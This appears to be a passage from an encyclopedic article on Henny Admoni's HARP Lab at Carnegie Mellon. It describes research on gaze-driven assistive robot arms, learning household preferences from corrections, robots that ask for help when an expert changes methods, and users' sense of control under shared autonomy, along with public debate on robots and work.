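In June 2020, Admoni received a research grant from Japan's Okawa Foundation, which helped fund the cup study. That October, she received the A. Nico Habermann Career Development Professorship in Computer Science. On 28 June 2022, she gave an Early Career Spotlight talk at Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading robotics conference. Aronson presented the cup study there the same day. According to the HARP Lab, Admoni received tenure in spring 2026.

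Other students extended the lab's interests beyond robot arms. Stephanie Valencia studied augmentative and alternative communication devices, which speak for people who cannot rely on their own speech. The HARP Lab describes her subject as "conversational agency", meaning how people who use these devices pursue their own aims in a conversation. She also worked with Admoni on designing small robot "sidekicks" for these users. Abhijat Biswas studied drivers' gaze, working on DReyeVR, a virtual-reality driving simulator for behavioural research, and on what drivers notice in their peripheral vision, which an eye tracker cannot record directly. His paper on using human gaze to supervise driving agents won a best-paper award at a 2022 robot-learning workshop.

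### Gaze and robot arms in 2026

Using gaze to train a robot reduces the trouble with ambiguous glances, since a stray look during training does not send an arm towards the wrong cup. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to robot arms with far more data than HARMONIC offers, recording 20 people's gaze during 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. HARMONIC covers one task and records gaze from the person's viewpoint, but *GazeAct*'s participants watched through the robot's cameras, so their gaze points matched the images the robot would learn from.

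The researchers then trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and rewarded it for attending to the places where people had looked. Across 18 tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Once trained, the robot needs no eye tracker. It also works by itself, so the method improves its skill but doesn't help it infer what a particular user wants.

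GAMMA, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, is closer to Admoni's original aim. As Tay, Yan and colleagues describe in *Intent at a Glance* (2026), it needs no joystick or training on the particular task. The user wears smart glasses and looks at the relevant objects, for example a coffee pod and then a coffee machine. The system marks where the user looked on an image. From this, a vision-language model, an AI model that works with both pictures and text, infers what the user wants done, and the robot does it. The best model tested inferred the intention correctly in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes and 73% of 45 more varied ones.

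General knowledge about coffee pods and machines provides some of the context that the HARP Lab's models lacked. But GAMMA counts a look only if it lasts at least two seconds, and an ordinary fixation usually lasts no more than half a second. GAMMA therefore depends on deliberate looks and would miss most of the quick, natural glances that Aronson and Admoni tried to use.

In a study with six students without impairments, Tay and colleagues compared GAMMA with a panel of virtual buttons that the students operated with their eyes to steer the arm step by step. GAMMA took less than half as much of the students' time, but four of the six preferred the panel, partly because it gave them more direct control and let them correct mistakes as they went.

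## User control, robot learning and public views on robots and AI, up to 2026

In the 2020s, Admoni and her students began to study people's lasting preferences and how much control people keep while a robot helps them. Someone may have firm views for years on how to load a dishwasher, for example, whereas their goal when steering a robot arm towards a cup ends once they have the cup.

### Learning how someone sets a table

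Ben Newman, who led the work on the HARMONIC dataset, wrote his doctoral thesis on household preferences, with Admoni and Kris Kitani as his advisers. In *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (2024), he treats assistance as a problem of "value alignment", by which he means fitting a robot's actions to one user's preferences. If someone wants the bowls on the top rack, an aligned robot puts them there, even if the dishwasher's manual recommends the bottom.

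A common way to learn preferences, also used to tune large language models, is to show many people pairs of options and record which they choose. Newman objects that collecting the answers takes a lot of effort, and that people may choose differently in an abstract example than in the middle of a chore. He wanted robots to learn during the chore itself, from things people do anyway, such as moving a cup that the robot has put in the wrong place.

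Newman first checked whether one model of behaviour could work for everyone. Using HARMONIC, he trained a model to recognise five patterns in people's gaze and joystick movements, such as when their eyes follow the moving arm. The best version was right 70% of the time. When he tested a model on people whose data it had not trained on, average accuracy fell to 60%, ranging from 46% for one person to 70% for another. He took this as evidence that robots need to adapt to each user. That is plausible, but the test covered only eight people, so the model may have had too few examples to learn what people have in common.

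For a harder test, Newman had 199 people each lay five virtual tables online, using any of 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery, which they could place and turn freely. His system, DegustaBot, gave a vision-language model up to four of a person's tables as examples and had it predict another.

To score a prediction, Newman shifted and rotated the whole arrangement until it fitted the person's real table as closely as possible. He then calculated the remaining error,

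√((1/*N*) × Σ *d*²),

where *N* is the number of objects and *d* is the distance between an object's predicted and actual positions, with *d*² added up over all the objects. A place setting that is perfect except for being too far to the left therefore has an error of zero.

| Source of the arrangement | Error below 0.05 | Error below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, repairing their own table after a random disturbance | 78.7% | 92.0% |
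| A copy of one of the person's other tables | 58.6% | 74.5% |
| DegustaBot, version using images | 48.3% | 66.6% |
| Another person, working from the same kind of examples | 43.2% | 66.9% |
| The closest match in the rest of the data | 5.2% | 18.2% |

DegustaBot did about as well as a person doing the same task, but copying an earlier table worked better than either. Newman points out that the copying method had perfect information about where the objects were. The result also suggests that many people laid their tables in much the same way each time. If so, a system could score well without learning why they like that arrangement. DegustaBot was poor at choosing the tableware. With four examples, one version picked exactly the right object 9% of the time, compared with 4% for a random pick from the right category.

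The error measure also has a problem. Newman showed participants altered versions of their own tables and asked how well these matched their preferences. When the error was below 0.05, 97% of people found a table acceptable if the changes were structured, but only 30% did if the changes were random. People were evidently judging something other than distance, as Newman recognised, so a robot could score well and still lay a table its owner disliked.

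### Learning from corrections

Examples were not enough to match people's preferences exactly, so Newman turned to corrections. In a simulation of chores such as loading a dishwasher, the user picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the user moves it if the place is wrong. The robot keeps a score for every pairing of an object with a place. It changes the scores only after a correction, lowering the score for the place it chose and raising the score for the place the user chose by the same amount.

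A robot that starts with an empty table of scores needs many corrections, so Newman trained a larger neural network on 1,000 simulated users to fill in the initial scores from what the current user had done so far. Before any further adjustment, the robot chose the right place 77% of the time with five objects and five places, 67% with ten of each and 41% with 25 of each. A simpler model with the same kind of training was right 67%, 52% and 29% of the time.

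With 25 objects and 25 places, each update to the score table takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, while retraining the large network takes about 400 million, so the robot can learn without keeping the user waiting. When the simulated users suddenly changed their preferences, Newman's method lost the least accuracy, although the retrained network recovered faster in the largest setting.

In this design, a correction for one glass bowl does not change the scores for other glass objects. In a separate simulation, Newman instead described objects by qualities such as material and shape. The robot could then apply what it had learned to unfamiliar objects, but only when the simulated user treated similar objects alike.

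All of these corrections came from simulated users, which never overlooked or ignored a mistake. Newman also raises a problem that better data would not solve. People sometimes act against their own wider aims, like a motorcyclist who wants to be safe but doesn't wear a helmet, and a robot that learns only from behaviour will tend to follow the behaviour rather than the aim. Two people in the same household may also have incompatible preferences about the dishwasher.

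### When the user changes their method

Michelle Zhao, another doctoral student in the lab, worked on robots that ask for help instead of waiting for a correction. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) begins with a robot that has learned a task by imitating an expert, who may later start doing the task differently. Zhao presented the work at a robot-learning workshop in April 2025.

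One existing method trains several models on the same demonstrations and has the robot ask for help when their predictions vary widely. The trouble is that if the expert has changed methods since the demonstrations, the models may all agree on the old one. Zhao and colleagues instead have the robot put a range around each action it predicts and check the range against what the expert actually does. Whenever the expert gives feedback, the robot changes the width *q* of the range by

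(*γ*/*p*) × (*miss* − *α*).

Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, *α* is the share of misses the designer will tolerate, *γ* sets the size of the adjustment, and *p* is the probability of getting feedback at that moment. Without feedback, the range stays the same.

Suppose *α* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.01 and *p* is 0.2. A miss widens the range by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, because the method is designed for a miss rate of 10%. Dividing by *p* gives rare feedback more weight. When the range exceeds a set threshold, the robot asks for help.

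In simulation, the robot carried a cup to the expert's preferred spot, and this preference changed partway through the experiment. With the new method, the share of time the expert spent giving feedback rose from about 20% to 60% as soon as the preference changed. With the method based on disagreement between models, it reached only about 30%, and the robot adapted more slowly. The two methods performed similarly when the preference stayed the same, and also when the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, so the new method's advantage is mainly in detecting that the expert's preference has changed.

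The researchers then used a real robot arm, which learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard in a straight path. When the expert switched to a zigzag, the robot began asking for more help. After retraining, it followed a more distinct zigzag than with two of the three rival methods. With the third, the robot did not ask for help in every session, but when it did, it asked in a similar pattern.

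The researchers acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee for the miss rate applies only in the long run, while a robot's task may last a minute. The value of *p* is a more practical difficulty.

 

The researchers gave unprompted feedback a fixed chance of 20% in the main simulations and the whiteboard test, and of 50% or 90% in further simulations. In the whiteboard test, the interface produced the 20% rate by prompting the expert at random. At home, people are more likely to step in when something goes wrong, and a robot that misjudges how often they step in will set its range badly.

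*Adapting by Analogy*, a related project that Pranay Gupta presented in September 2025, deals with changes in a robot's surroundings. An expert helps the robot match an unfamiliar object to one it knows, for example by lining up their edges, so that it can reuse what it learned from the familiar one. The researchers tested this on two real tasks with new objects and backgrounds.

### How much control people feel they have

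A robot that asks for help or accepts corrections leaves the user some control, but how much control the user feels is a separate matter. Psychologists study this feeling as the sense of agency, a person's sense of causing an action and its results. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), Collier, Narayan and Admoni measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects on a table.

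The arm blended the person's commands with the robot's, much as in HARMONIC, at an autonomy level from 0 (the person alone) to 1 (the robot alone). The blend affected only the direction of movement, while the person's joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped if they released it. The robot also had correct information about which object the person was reaching for, so an error in predicting the goal could not have caused any loss in the person's sense of control.

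Each participant picked up a small can ten times, in five pairs of attempts, without knowing the autonomy level. After each pair, they judged which attempt involved more help and rated statements about the second attempt, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Most could detect a 0.2 difference in autonomy level but not a 0.1 difference.

As autonomy rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. People tended to report a greater sense of agency when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (correlation 0.52). In some high-autonomy attempts, the path was nearly ideal and the agency score was still above neutral, so the researchers do not consider the trade-off unavoidable.

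The drop in users' sense of control is more informative than the shorter path. The robot always steered straight for the object, so giving it more influence would almost certainly shorten the path. The correlation also treats 120 attempts as independent although each person made five, so its very small p-value (below 10⁻⁸) is hard to trust.

Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor part of a person's sense of agency by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. If the person pushes forward while the robot steers right with equal strength, the arm moves about 18 degrees off the person's course at an autonomy level of 0.25 and about 72 degrees off at 0.75. If both steer forward, the angle is zero at any level. This measure fits a theory in which people compare the result they expected with what happened, and feel less in control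 when the two differ. In the experiment, larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores.

In the second part of the study, participants could set the autonomy level themselves with a dial while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5, and the average level was at or near that in 54% of the 192 attempts. It was around 1 in another 20% and 0 in 5%. In two-thirds of attempts, people didn't touch the dial after starting. The researchers acknowledge that the starting position may have influenced these choices and that using the dial took mental effort, so the results are weak evidence of how much help people would choose without a default.

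Collier and colleagues recruited from a general participant pool at the university, not specifically among people with motor impairments, and they caution against applying the findings directly to disabled users. They do cite an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control of an assistive arm than with full autonomy, even though full autonomy took much less effort.

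Collier's participants felt most in control when the robot did not help at all. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, says instead that studies consistently find shared autonomy preserves the sense of agency better than either manual or fully automated control. The review's comparison with full automation is easy to accept, since sharing control leaves the user something to do, but its comparison with manual control conflicts with Collier's result.

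People's sense of control does not depend entirely on having a joystick. *Control Without Control* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, examines two assistive systems that respond to people's natural behaviour instead of explicit commands. In interviews and other accounts of their experience, users said they had less work to do and still felt in control.

The analysis was qualitative, so its results can't be compared with Collier's scores, but it suggests that a robot that reads signals such as gaze might be able to do more without making people feel that it has taken over.

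### Stockholm and tenure

Admoni was a scholar in residence at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm from 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2025. Her project was about the safety of robots that learn, which can behave unpredictably in situations their training data did not cover. She planned to combine techniques from AI and software engineering with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has certain properties.

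She returned to Carnegie Mellon in September 2025. One HARP Lab page dates her tenure to July 2025 and another to spring 2026. Her title doesn't show which is correct, because she was already an associate professor while in Stockholm.

### Public views on robots, trust and work

In 2017, Admoni hoped that robots would free carers to provide human company, and she estimated that dexterous robot nannies were 20 to 30 years away.

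By 2026, some homes had robots, but for much narrower jobs than a nanny's. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that many people use wheelchair-mounted arms for daily help, while relatively few other robots that handle objects are used repeatedly in homes. These arms assist an adult who decides what to do, whereas a nanny has to look after a child who may do anything. This is consistent with the forecast so far, though the forecast's earliest date is still more than ten years away.

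In 2018, Admoni discussed trust on the radio programme Science Friday, in a segment about how people and robots can come to understand each other when the robot doesn't look or talk like a person. In May 2019, the HARP Lab demonstrated its research to UNITE HERE, a large hospitality workers' union, and discussed the future of work with the union. In January 2020, Admoni spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos about robots that anticipate people's needs, an idea she pursued in the CAREER project she began that year. In November 2022, she answered questions from the public about robotics in a WIRED video, including some about jobs and humanoid robots.

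Her 2017 account of care work assumes that robots will assist workers rather than replace them. The main objection is that past automation may be a poor guide. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work* explains that new technologies have historically created about as many jobs as they destroyed, but some people argue that automation is now taking on physical and cognitive work at the same time. Earlier changes also took generations, which gave workers time to find other work.

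Many roboticists doubt that humanoids will replace most human workers by 2050. At a conference in China, most of the thousands who attended a debate voted against that proposition, and the majority grew after they had heard the arguments. Even if they are right, particular occupations, including care, could still lose many jobs. If a robot saves a carer two hours a day, the employer can let the carer spend that time talking with clients, or give the carer more clients and hire fewer people.
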